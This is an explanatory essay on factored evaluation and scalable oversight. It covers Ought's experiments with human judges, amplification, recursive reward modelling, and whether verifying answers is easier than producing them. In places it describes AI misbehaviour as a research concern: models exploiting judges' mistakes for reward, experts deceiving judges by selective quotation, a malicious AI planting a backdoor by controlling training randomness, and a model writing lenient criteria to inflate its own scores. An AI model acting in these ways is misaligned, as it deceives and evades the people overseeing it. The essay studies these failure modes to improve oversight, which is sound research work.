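The shortcut works only if the model practises on the kinds of subquestions that judges will ask. If judges reward a model only for its advice about surgery, its training doesn't check whether it summarises Reddit posts accurately. The model also loses some accuracy at each level. In the toy problems, it answered a question correctly slightly less often than the subquestions, because several of those had to be right at once.

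### Choosing a subquestion

The new judge sees only the subquestion and its answers, so the subquestion has to include all the context she needs. "How strong is that argument?" makes sense only if the argument is included. The subquestion also has to be easier than the question above it. "Is the surgery safe?" is barely easier than asking whether to have it, while the question about the posts is much easier because the posts contain the answer.

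Hiding the rest of the tree from a judge saves time and can also reduce bias. A judge who knew about the surgery might prefer a summary of the posts because it supported the decision she already favoured. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a similar problem with language models, which may answer a subquestion using irrelevant information from the original question without saying so. The paper's remedy was to have the model answer each subquestion in a new context.

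How much the subquestions need to help depends on how the judge's verdict will be used. Christiano and colleagues required only that the subanswers "help *at all*". If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy, the single copy can learn from them. In their transit example, a person might compare the usefulness of the two designs, then the costs, and then look for risks in each. This is probably better than a snap judgement, so it would be good enough for a round of training. But if a city has to build one of the designs, and the better-looking one has a tunnel that will flood, the subquestions have to reveal that.

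Ought collected several general strategies from participants in the experiments. One was to split both answers into separate claims and ask the experts for evidence on each. Another was to have the experts state how likely each answer was to be better and which parts were likely to mislead. Paul Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, proposed always asking the experts how to choose between the two answers, then doing what the winning reply recommends. This lets the judge benefit from what the experts know about judging. But a dishonest expert will recommend whatever procedure favours its own answer, so another judge has to choose between procedures, which may be no easier. Ought thought none of these strategies was sufficient by itself.

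Stuhlmüller later admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples of splitting questions. They were about ordinary matters, such as rough numerical estimates, that an educated person can divide up after a minute's thought. If the expert's answer depends on concepts that no judge has met, the subquestions have to amount to a general method for learning those concepts and reasoning with them, which he expected to be harder to get right. The surgery example also makes the procedure look easier than it is, because the patient already understands words like "cost" and "complications".

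### Amplification with rewards

Stuhlmüller considered factored evaluation effectively the same thing as iterated amplification with reinforcement learning. Amplification with rewards is a way of training a model, whereas factored evaluation would also work with human experts and no training at all. When the expert is a model, the two are nearly identical. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, set out the training step. The model is given a question Y and produces an answer X. A judge who has copies of the model to help her then answers the question "How good is answer X to Y?" Training changes the model's internal settings in the direction

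(judge's score for X) × ∇ log p(X),

where p(X) is the probability that the model gives answer X, and ∇ log p(X) is the direction of change that makes X more likely. Answers with high scores therefore become more common. Ought's judges choose between two answers instead of scoring one, but the choice has the same effect.

Unlike plain imitation, training with rewards lets the model try answers that the judge and her helpers might never have thought of. Some of these will be better than anything the judge could produce, but others will exploit her mistakes. Wei Dai pointed out that if training goes on long enough, the model will find an answer that gets a high score without being good, and training will make that answer more likely. William_S agreed, and added that imitation has the same problem if the people being imitated search for the highest-scoring answer. He hoped that the judge could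 examine each new answer more thoroughly as the model tried more of them, but nobody had shown that this would work.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes what each kind of training would produce if it worked perfectly. Imitation would produce a model that behaves like an enormous tree of people consulting each other. Rewards would produce a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model acts to win the approval of the person below it, who judges with the help of an earlier model. He thought it would be difficult to guarantee anything about the second tree, since its behaviour depends on all of those models, any of which might have learned to win approval without deserving it.

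### Helpers that are agents themselves

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a similar method called recursive reward modelling. A user first trains an agent on tasks she can judge unaided. That agent helps her evaluate a second agent on harder tasks, the second helps her evaluate a third, and so on. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for instance, she would use helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Her feedback trains a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict her judgement and scores the novel-writing agent.

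Like factored evaluation, this scheme breaks down the work of judging. But the pieces can be large, and the user can know a lot about the whole. A helper can be an agent that works on a long assignment, such as reading an entire novel. The user doesn't need a second novel to compare with the first, or a new judge for each report. She trusts the reports because of how she trained the helpers earlier.

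Leike and colleagues made much the same induction argument as the one for factored evaluation, and it has the same weak point. If the user forgets to evaluate some aspect of the novel, the agent may do anything with that aspect. They suggested having one agent propose how to split up the evaluation while another looks for what the proposal leaves out. They also left open whether small errors by one agent would lead to larger errors in the next.

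Amplification with rewards scores each answer as soon as the model gives it, whereas recursive reward modelling can score the outcome of a long series of actions. According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, this should make recursive reward modelling better at teaching long-term strategies. The drawback is that the agents in the tree might each pursue a different final result and compete for control over it.

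### Reasoning steps and checklists

Another way to break down evaluation is to score each step of the expert's reasoning. A model that does this is called a process reward model. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a grader can often check each step separately, while steps in open-ended work often have no correct answers to check them against.

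In factored evaluation, the expert can reach its answer in any way, even one that nobody can follow. The judge chooses the subquestions, and the one about Reddit posts need not match anything the surgeon thought about. The breakdown is closer to the expert's own reasoning when the expert submits a claim tree, an argument laid out as a main claim with subclaims and evidence below it. In the film review experiment, Ought showed each judge a single step of such a tree, whereas the judge in a debate between two AI systems usually sees the whole exchange. But Ought's judges were still scoring the argument that the expert chose to present, which may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer.

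A checklist also divides an evaluation into small questions, but somebody writes all of them in advance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *RLAC* that open-ended tasks involve so many criteria, often unstated, that checking them all is impractical and assessments are incomplete. A judge in factored evaluation can decide what to ask after seeing the answers. If the expert recommends surgery because it saves money, the judge can ask about the price of glasses, which would be a waste of time if the recommendation were based on convenience. The disadvantage is that two judges may ask different questions about the same answer and reach different verdicts, while a checklist applies the same questions to every answer.

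Some recent systems also use trees and small evaluations, but they split the task itself. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model divides a problem into subtasks, gives each to a copy of itself with a fresh context, and writes the criteria it uses to score the result. The researchers saw that if they rewarded the criteria for raising the task score, the model could learn to raise its scores by writing lenient criteria, without improving its work. They therefore used an outside judge to train the model to write criteria, but that judge never scores the subtasks directly.

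## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Factored evaluation asks people to judge work that they could not have done themselves, so it can succeed only if judging is in some way easier than doing. One of Ought's reasons for switching to it was that judging is easier, though Ought claimed only that this holds "in many cases". Its one example was Sudoku, where checking a finished puzzle is easier than solving it. The same may not be true of the open-ended questions that Ought cared about.

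### A short and complete test

A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each of these 27 groups must contain the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. To check a solution, someone reads every group, 243 digits in all, and makes sure that the grid still contains the clues printed in the puzzle. This check is short, whereas solving the puzzle may mean trying many digits that turn out to be wrong. Any grid that passes is a correct solution, so the checker doesn't need to know how the solver found it or whether the solver is honest.

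A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Checking a completed Sudoku with 100 rows means reading 300 rows, columns and boxes of 100 numbers each, or 30,000 numbers in total. Nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large Sudoku quickly in the same sense. Whether such a method exists for every problem in NP is the open question known as P versus NP, and most computer scientists believe the answer is no. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike cited this belief as formal support for the view that evaluation is easier than generation.

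But NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. If P ≠ NP, checking is easier than solving for some of these problems, but that wouldn't show how many of the questions people care about are like that. "Should I have laser eye surgery?" has no quick check. For some formal problems, checking an answer is harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

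### Seventeen million lines that nobody reads

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of an answer that is hard to verify. Somebody would have to check every step rigorously. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

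A fairly small program at the core of Lean checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. This requires no knowledge of prime numbers, and people don't have to trust Claude, only the checker and the statement of the theorem. A bug in the checker could let a false step through, which is a good reason to run more than one. Someone who knows the subject also has to read the theorem and its definitions, which are very short compared with the proof, to make sure that they express the Riemann hypothesis and not some easier claim that resembles it.

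This case is about as favourable to factored evaluation as any could be, with millions of tiny judgements that each need almost no context. It is so favourable because Alpöge and Claude did the extra work of spelling out every step of the proof in Lean. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that people can often make checking easier by doing some work in advance, such as preparing an answer key for a maths contest or a set of tests for a program.

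Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, imagines an AI that gives him a proof that one particular refrigerator is the best choice by his own long-term values. A program could check every step, but the proof would rest on some formal description of those values, and Wentworth says he doesn't understand them well enough to tell whether the description is correct. Mathematicians had agreed for generations on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but with an open-ended question, working out exactly what is being asked is a large part of the job.

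### What a finished answer can hide

A report on laser eye surgery could contain only true sentences and still not mention that many patients have dry eyes afterwards. A judge who checks it sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, she has to know what a complete report would include, which is part of the knowledge she was paying the expert to provide.

The report could also answer the wrong question. It might carefully compare surgery with glasses when contact lenses would suit the patient better than either. Wentworth thinks people often can't judge what they buy because they don't know what to pay attention to. He had often sat at a desk until his neck hurt, and he realised only after some investigation that the position of the chair and screen made him hold his head at an awkward angle. He could have tested the chair in the shop without thinking to check the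 angle of his head.

Other flaws take years to appear. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but takes years to test. Even then, the result may not show who did good work. Wentworth describes a product with a hundred parts, each made by a different worker, that fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, a worker can't tell whether his part was to blame without a large and expensive investigation.

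Software can contain deliberate defects. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI that writes code for training another model and secretly controls the random numbers the code uses. That alone can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will read the code and approve it. She also can't test the code by running it if it might be dangerous, and Leike thought that rewriting it from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw. This is a substantial concession from a leading defender of the premise that checking is easier than producing, because Ought's experts will deceive the judge whenever deception scores better.

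### Conference papers and refrigerators

Leike still thought that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones that they couldn't build. Companies put far less effort into assessing employees than the employees put into their jobs, and he argued that promotions would be close to random if these assessments were uninformative.

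His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours judging it. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. The reviews contain some information, but less than it seems from the 77% figure. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly because both would reject so many, and committees that agree can still be wrong if they share the same blind spots.

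Paul Christiano makes a similar argument about research and development. He says it is much easier to confirm that a computer chip is good than to design and build one, and much easier to see that a theory in physics explains the known facts than to invent the theory. He thinks the same is true of philosophy papers, though he admits that the evidence there is less objective.

In the clearest of these examples, the evaluator can see a result, such as a chip running programs or the score of a match. A reader called DirectedEvolution gave similar examples in reply to *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023), including the iPhone, the Moon landing and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which were all hard to achieve but easy to test. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing Americans on the Moon without knowing how to design a rocket. But Louis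 XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine by offering a prize, however large, because in his day there was no standard way to test whether a treatment worked.

Wentworth gives the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid someone to write a simple app to track his customers. His uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy, but he couldn't have told a competent developer from an incompetent one beforehand. Wentworth thinks buying expert work goes well mainly when the buyer could have done it himself or when the product is so standard that other experts notice bad work. He suspects that most things in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he has never noticed.

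One reader objected that Wentworth was attacking a different claim. Christiano says that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy, so a refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample only if building a better one would be less work than finding the faults. Another reader agreed that choosing a refrigerator isn't known to be in NP, but said this is because nobody has written it down as a computational problem, not because it would take too much computing power. Both points are fair, but the first doesn't help Ought much. Even if judging surgeons is easier than performing surgery, it can still be far too hard for a patient who has to pick the right one. Wentworth made a related point that if people can't verify even one of the properties they must verify to be safe from an AI system, being able to verify the others doesn't help.

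### Finding a flaw and confirming it

The judge in factored evaluation has a rival expert who wants to point out mistakes. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike considers a language model that writes an entire code base containing subtle bugs. A person would struggle to find them, but if a second model points to a possible bug, she can much more easily decide whether it is real. Leike's 2022 essay reports that people who had critiques from a model found 50% more flaws than people working alone, although the task was not hard.

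This gives the judge something closer to a problem in NP. If the rival says a program has a bug, the judge can check the bug it points to. To confirm that the program has no bugs, she would have to rule out every possible one, so the rival's failure to find a bug doesn't show that there are none.

Wentworth and Christiano have argued about how far this helps. Wentworth said that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if the penalty for a missed error were death. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching each fraud would be enough for delegating work to AI. He also asked for an example of a software flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that people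 mostly wouldn't notice such examples even if they were common, and he took the unreliability of juries as a sign that people can fail to recognise a sound objection when a lawyer makes one. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and he said laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. The contest is decent evidence about tricks that people can devise, but a far more capable expert might find tricks that nobody can explain to a layperson, or might write an argument whose flaw even a rival expert can't locate.

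The judge could also reject any answer that she can't check. For example, someone who has asked for a program that stops can refuse one she can't follow and ask for a simpler one. This protects her, but it favours answers that are easy to defend over answers that are right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that has to predict the next word of a document and defend its choice before a judge. Its best guess may depend on thousands of faint patterns that it can't put into words. If a different word is easier to argue for, the AI may do better by choosing it. An experienced doctor who senses that something is wrong with a patient can be in the same position.

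### Time, skill and small pieces

People who say that checking is easier may mean that it takes less time, that it needs less skill, or that several people can split it into small pieces. All three are true of a Sudoku. Checking is faster than solving, a child can do it, and 27 children could each check one row, column or box. For other tasks, any one of the three can be true without the other two.

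Reviewing a conference paper takes about a hundredth of the time needed to write it, but reviewers need much the same training as authors. Reviewing is also hard to split into page-by-page checks, because originality depends on the whole paper and on what others in the field have done.

Suppose a shoemaker makes a pair of boots in two days, and a customer wants to know whether they will hurt on a month-long walk. She can find out without any training, but only by walking in them for a month. The test can't be split among thirty people who each wear the boots for a day, because none of them would discover a pain that begins in the third week. Checking the boots therefore takes less skill than making them, but more time.

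Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, another of Wei's examples, takes about as long as adding them and needs the same school arithmetic. But if the carried digits are written above the columns, 900 people can each check one column.

Factored evaluation requires checking an answer to take less skill than producing it, and the checking must be able to be split into small pieces. Whether checking is also faster matters less, because someone without the expertise may be unable to produce the answer however long she works, although slow checks would be expensive over large amounts of training. Leike's comparison between 12 hours and 1,000 hours therefore concerns speed, the least important of the three, and the NeurIPS reviewers he describes are experts themselves, so their example doesn't show that checking takes less skill.

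*Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, considers when people need experience of making something to judge it. Film critics assess camerawork without operating a camera, and wine critics rate wines they couldn't make, yet many people worry that students who never write code will be unable to judge the code an AI writes for them. The paper proposes that the difference depends partly on whether the finished product shows everything that determines its quality, or whether quality also depends on how someone made it. It also depends on whether evaluators can learn what they need from others or only by doing the work. On this view, people who stop producing work will lose the ability to judge only some kinds of it. The paper suggests training with simulations when the product shows everything, records of the process when it doesn't, and a modest amount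 of hands-on practice when neither is feasible.

A judge may need to know how a result was produced. If researchers in a medical trial tried twenty analyses and published only the one that worked, their article can be misleading even if every number in it is correct. The judge can discover this only if she asks how many analyses they ran and gets an honest answer, or if a rival expert has access to the records. Splitting the article into smaller pieces won't help, because the other nineteen analyses aren't in any of them.

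### How well models and experts find errors

Recchia and colleagues (2026) tested how well checkers find known errors in long answers. Their datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. Specialists had either confirmed that each answer was sound or marked what was wrong with it. Leading models from 2024 and 2025 had to judge whether each answer was sound and identify the error if it wasn't. Human experts did the same tasks for several of the datasets.

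The first pair of columns below gives F1 scores, which are high when a checker recognises most of the sound answers and seldom calls a flawed one sound. A perfect score is 1. The second pair gives the share of flawed answers or sentences for which the checker named the same error as the specialists.

| What the checker read | Sound or flawed: best model | Sound or flawed: experts | Naming the error: best model | Naming the error: experts |
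|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to difficult medical questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that are right about a program for the wrong reasons | not tested | not tested | 40% | 26% |
| Single sentences on US contract and evidence law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Single sentences on surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
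| Single sentences on Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

The medical expert was a single clinician, who checked the answers poorly, failing to name the error in about two-thirds of the flawed ones. A group might have done much better, since several clinicians had worked together on the reference judgements. On surgery, where the expert score came from a majority vote of three clinicians, people and models did about equally well.

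The third row is the most worrying for factored evaluation. Its arguments all reached the correct verdict on a program but misidentified what was wrong with it, and both people and models usually missed the mistake. A judge who checks only whether a conclusion seems right could keep rewarding this kind of bad reasoning. But some of the low score may reflect disagreement about how to describe an error, since the human experts often didn't match each other either.

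Knowing the right answer also helped. On graduate-level science questions, the best model found the first error in 69% of flawed solutions. When OpenAI's o3 could compare the flawed solution with a correct one, it found the first error in 79%. Ought's judge also sees two answers, but nobody tells her which one is correct.

These results show how good the checkers were, but not whether they could have produced the answers themselves. Many of the errors were also artificial, written by experts or by models told to introduce them. An expert trained to fool a judge might make different kinds of mistakes.

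### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model recognises good answers and how well it produces them. To measure it in advanced mathematics, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent competition problems and had three models write step-by-step solutions. Mathematicians then marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and judged 58% correct. A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

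The marking took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, and included several rounds of review. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most 15 minutes to write a solution. Checking a machine's work can easily take a person longer than the machine took to produce it.

Models did better at checking their own solutions than at writing them. The share of steps they judged as the mathematicians had was almost always higher than the share they had got right. Pandit and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that verification is easier, but the comparison favors checking. A model that approved every step without reading it would agree with the mathematicians on exactly the correct steps, so its two shares would be equal. The weaker models approved almost every step, including the wrong ones. GPT-5, the best checker, averaged 87% across correct and incorrect steps. Models that were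 better at solving hard problems also tended to be better checkers, which suggests that checking such proofs takes much of the same skill.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often answers are correct among those a checker accepts than among all answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. The gain would be zero for a checker that accepted everything, because 60% of the accepted answers would still be correct.

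Across 37 models and nine sets of questions, checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less with factual and scientific questions, where the checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver. Models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, so they gained most from checking answers from a different family of models and least from checking their own. This is a drawback for a scheme that uses the same model as both expert and judges.

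Multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, also showed little gain. Lu and colleagues said this was because there is no shortcut for checking the product, but the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published one in the 1970s. The checker multiplies both the original matrices and the proposed product by a random column of numbers and compares the results. For two matrices with 100 rows and columns, this takes 30,000 multiplications instead of the usual million. A few repetitions make it very unlikely that an error will be missed, but a checker has to know the method to benefit from it.

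The gap in difficulty between checking a fact and producing it depends on how often a model has seen that fact in training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that a made-up substance cures a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten sentences about each one. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could supply it. After further training on unrelated facts, they lost much of their ability to supply the answers but kept more of their ability to recognise them.

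The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about events between 2002 and 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise facts with very little coverage, such as many winning lottery numbers. They could recognise but not recall facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for facts with plenty of coverage, such as recent stock prices. Checking an answer is therefore easier than producing it only when the fact has a moderate amount of coverage, and a judge who has never come across a fact can't recognise it.

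Davidson and colleagues then changed their invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answers to open questions, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new and the old. A judge like this could approve both a surgeon's current advice and the outdated advice it replaced, with no good reason to prefer either.

They distinguish these factual gaps from computational ones, as in Sudoku, and from aesthetic ones, as when someone recognises that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but can't write like him. Open-ended tasks often resemble the aesthetic kind, where quality is hard to measure objectively. The premise is therefore hardest to test on the tasks where Ought most needs it to be true, because an experimenter can't count a judge's mistakes without knowing which answers are good.

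## Experiments with human judges who see only part of the material

Ought let its experts read a whole text but deliberately showed its judges very little of it. Anyone who had read the text could tell which answer was right, so Ought could count the judges' mistakes. The judges were in much the same position as a patient listening to two surgeons. People played every role, and the experiments used no machine learning.

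### A hundred words of a music review

In the 2019 experiments, a judge might have to decide what a critic on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. She could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, so she never saw the whole review. Two experts had read it, one who was honest and one who tried to trick her into accepting a plausible wrong answer. She could ask them up to six questions before choosing. Each question went to a different judge, as in the full procedure.

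The experts could say what they liked about the review, but they couldn't invent quotations or lie about where a quotation came from. Judges could therefore trust that quotations were real, but a malicious expert could still quote selectively. Suppose a critic writes that an hour of solo accordion ought to be unbearable, then explains why this one is wonderful. A malicious expert could quote only the first remark to support a false answer. The honest expert could reply by quoting the next sentence and showing that it directly follows the first, as long as the judge had enough characters left to read it.

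By October 2019, more than 60 people were together spending over 150 hours a week on the experiments. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on such questions. It gave no figure for how often the honest expert won, so the experiments provide little evidence of how far the method was from working, though they provide more evidence of what got in the way.

### Strategies, slips and an unfinished tree

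Ought set the experiment up as a game and expected players to discover good ways of questioning the experts once they knew the rules and got feedback on their results. Players did find some interesting tactics, but most suited only these rules and these album reviews. Such tactics made sense for players trying to win, but Ought wanted strategies that would also work on other open-ended questions. Its own staff found such strategies hard to devise. Ought concluded that a few people had to work on the problem for long stretches, and that a background in probability and logic helped.

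Ought recorded four strategies. Three of them guide the judge's questioning, for instance by having her ask the experts how she should decide. In the fourth, Factored Justification, each expert starts by setting out a complete argument in a standard format, with supporting points arranged under the main ones, so the judges only have to check the two arguments.

This means the judge no longer has to think up good questions, which the players had found difficult. But it lets the malicious expert decide how to structure its own argument. An expert who knows that judges will look for a bad step can spread the weakness over several steps that each look acceptable.

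Even skilled players sometimes misread a question or the text and picked the wrong answer by accident. In a tree, such an error also misleads the judge above. Ought decided that a malicious expert should never win just because someone had made an avoidable mistake, so it began to look into ensembling, which means giving the same small judgement to several people and letting them vote. This requires several times as much work for every judgement, and the trees were already too large.

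In the most extreme case, 22 people worked for over two months on one tree about an album review that a person could have read in a few minutes. They completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions but never reached an answer to the root question. The limit of six questions per judge does little to keep trees small. If every judge asks all six, there are 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions after two layers, and a third layer could add 216.

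An unfinished tree is useless as a test because it doesn't show whether the strategy would have led the first judge to the honest answer. Ought addressed this with Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree on one path to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. For example, if they disagree about the critic's view of the lyrics, they might accept what has been said about the production and argue only about the lyrics. The next judge's questions would narrow the dispute again.

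Trees of this kind do finish, but they test something slightly different, because an honest expert now has to know where the other side's case is weakest and bring the dispute there. If the case has several small weaknesses but no large one, there may be no single path that exposes it.

Ought then planned to have its staff design strategies instead of relying on participants to invent them. Participants would try these strategies on single-layer trees before moving on to deeper ones.

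### One step of an argument at a time

Ought published the next experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. It resembles Factored Justification, except that there is only one argument to check. An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to consider the claim at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a claim tree to support it. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

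Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, a judge saw only the claim. At depth 1, she also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, several subclaims supported the claim, and each subclaim had its own quotations for and against it.

A judge saw only one step of the tree, without the review or the other steps. In a depth-2 tree, the judge of the top step had to assume that all the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was, from 0% to 100%. Judges of the lower steps estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations.

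Ought collected 2,722 judgements. It made 51 trees and analysed only the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. A depth-2 tree had about four steps on average, and seven or eight people judged each step.

Ought combined the judges' scores into one by taking a percentile. A low percentile gives most weight to the sceptics. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step passed if its score was above a chosen cut-off, and the whole claim counted as true only if every step passed (the weakest-link rule).

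### Ten true claims and one false one

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accept. Ought cared most about precision, because accepting a false claim rewards an expert for deceiving the judges. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and cut-off that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
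|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: the claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1: the claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2: subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees, although Ought described the analysis as limited to 49.

At depth 0 the judges were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. This makes depth 0 a useful control. The judges couldn't tell from general knowledge which claims were likely, so whatever they achieved at depths 1 and 2 came from the arguments.

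The depth-0 row is also a reason for caution about the precision figures in the other rows. Judges who saw no evidence reached perfect precision because Ought chose the percentile and cut-off after seeing the data and found a combination that accepted only two claims, both true. Ought found the settings for depth 2 in the same way, and the precision of 0.91 there means that ten of the eleven accepted claims were true. Even if Ought had fixed the settings beforehand, ten out of eleven would be compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 0.59 to nearly 1.

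Depth 2 looks slightly better than depth 1, but the difference is one more true claim and one fewer false claim accepted. Ought said its results did not show that the two depths differ. The case for factored evaluation depends on larger trees letting judges assess harder arguments, and an improvement from depth 1 to depth 2 would have been the first sign that they do.

Other settings gave much worse results for the same depth-2 judgements. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Ought reported.

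| Percentile used for each step | Cut-off | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.60 |
| 50th (the median) | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.60 |

An expert that works for a score would care about the two middle columns. Under the first setting, a true claim succeeds 38% of the time and a false one 4% of the time, so honesty is a much better strategy. Under the second, the figures are 50% and 32%, and under the third, 25% and 16%. In both, a false claim succeeds nearly two-thirds as often as a true one, and an expert in training could learn which lies succeed most often.

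The strict setting gives each judge almost a veto, because with seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate anyone gave. An average depth-2 tree had about 32 judgements, and a single very low one was usually enough to get the claim rejected. This kept out nearly all the false claims, but also most of the true ones.

The judges disagreed widely about most steps. They also tended to believe what they read, since the average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including many that the experts had written as false. Some true claims seemed obvious to every judge, but none of the false ones struck all of them as clearly wrong. The experts who wrote the false claims thought they were much easier to recognize as false than the judges did.

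A low-scoring step was good evidence that a claim was false. With the 25th percentile as each step's score, nine trees with false claims had a step below 25%, compared with only one tree with a true claim. But the other 16 false claims had no step that weak, so the absence of a low-scoring step was only weak evidence that a claim was true.

### The high-school activists

Ought examined the mistakes under the middle setting in detail. One involved the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations from a review, one calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and another about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, but the remarks that suggested this, such as a mention that one of the group was a college graduate, were scattered through the review.

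Ought described the pattern with probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the supporting quotation and t the whole review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A careful judge who sees only the quotation gives the claim odds of at least 3 to 2, and one who reads the whole review gives it 1 to 9 or lower. The rest of the review therefore has to reduce the odds by a factor of at least 13.5. Suppose it does so through five separate remarks that each divide the odds by 1.7, for a total factor of about 14. A rebuttal had room for only about 200 characters, while a review might run to 5,000. If the rebuttal contains just one of the five remarks, the odds fall from 1.5 to about 0.88, and a careful judge will still consider the claim 47% likely.

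A judge who lacks relevant context can make an estimate that is reasonable for what she has seen but far from the truth. Training her or asking several others who have seen the same material would not bring the estimate close to the truth. Ought thought a quotation of 300 characters would have been enough in some cases, but in others the relevant context was spread over the whole review.

The claim about the film banned in China failed for a different reason. Anyone who read the subclaims closely could see that the link between the reviewer's excitement and the film's politics was missing, but the judges overlooked this. Ought considered this sort of oversight a substantial cause of eight of the nine false positives it examined (the summary figures imply eight false positives, not nine). Better instructions might help in these cases, as might a rebuttal in the opposing expert's own words.

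The short quotations hurt honest experts too. One critic showed sympathy for a film by describing what its heroine, Ruth, has to put up with: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a smoke-belching truck she gets stuck behind, and a man in a bar who spoils her novel. No single sentence conveys much about the quality of the film, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. Indirect evidence like this contributed to six of the judges' twelve rejections of true claims.

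Ought hoped that larger trees would allow for such nuances. They might, but under the weakest-link rule each added step also makes a sound argument more likely to fail.

### The method or the set-up

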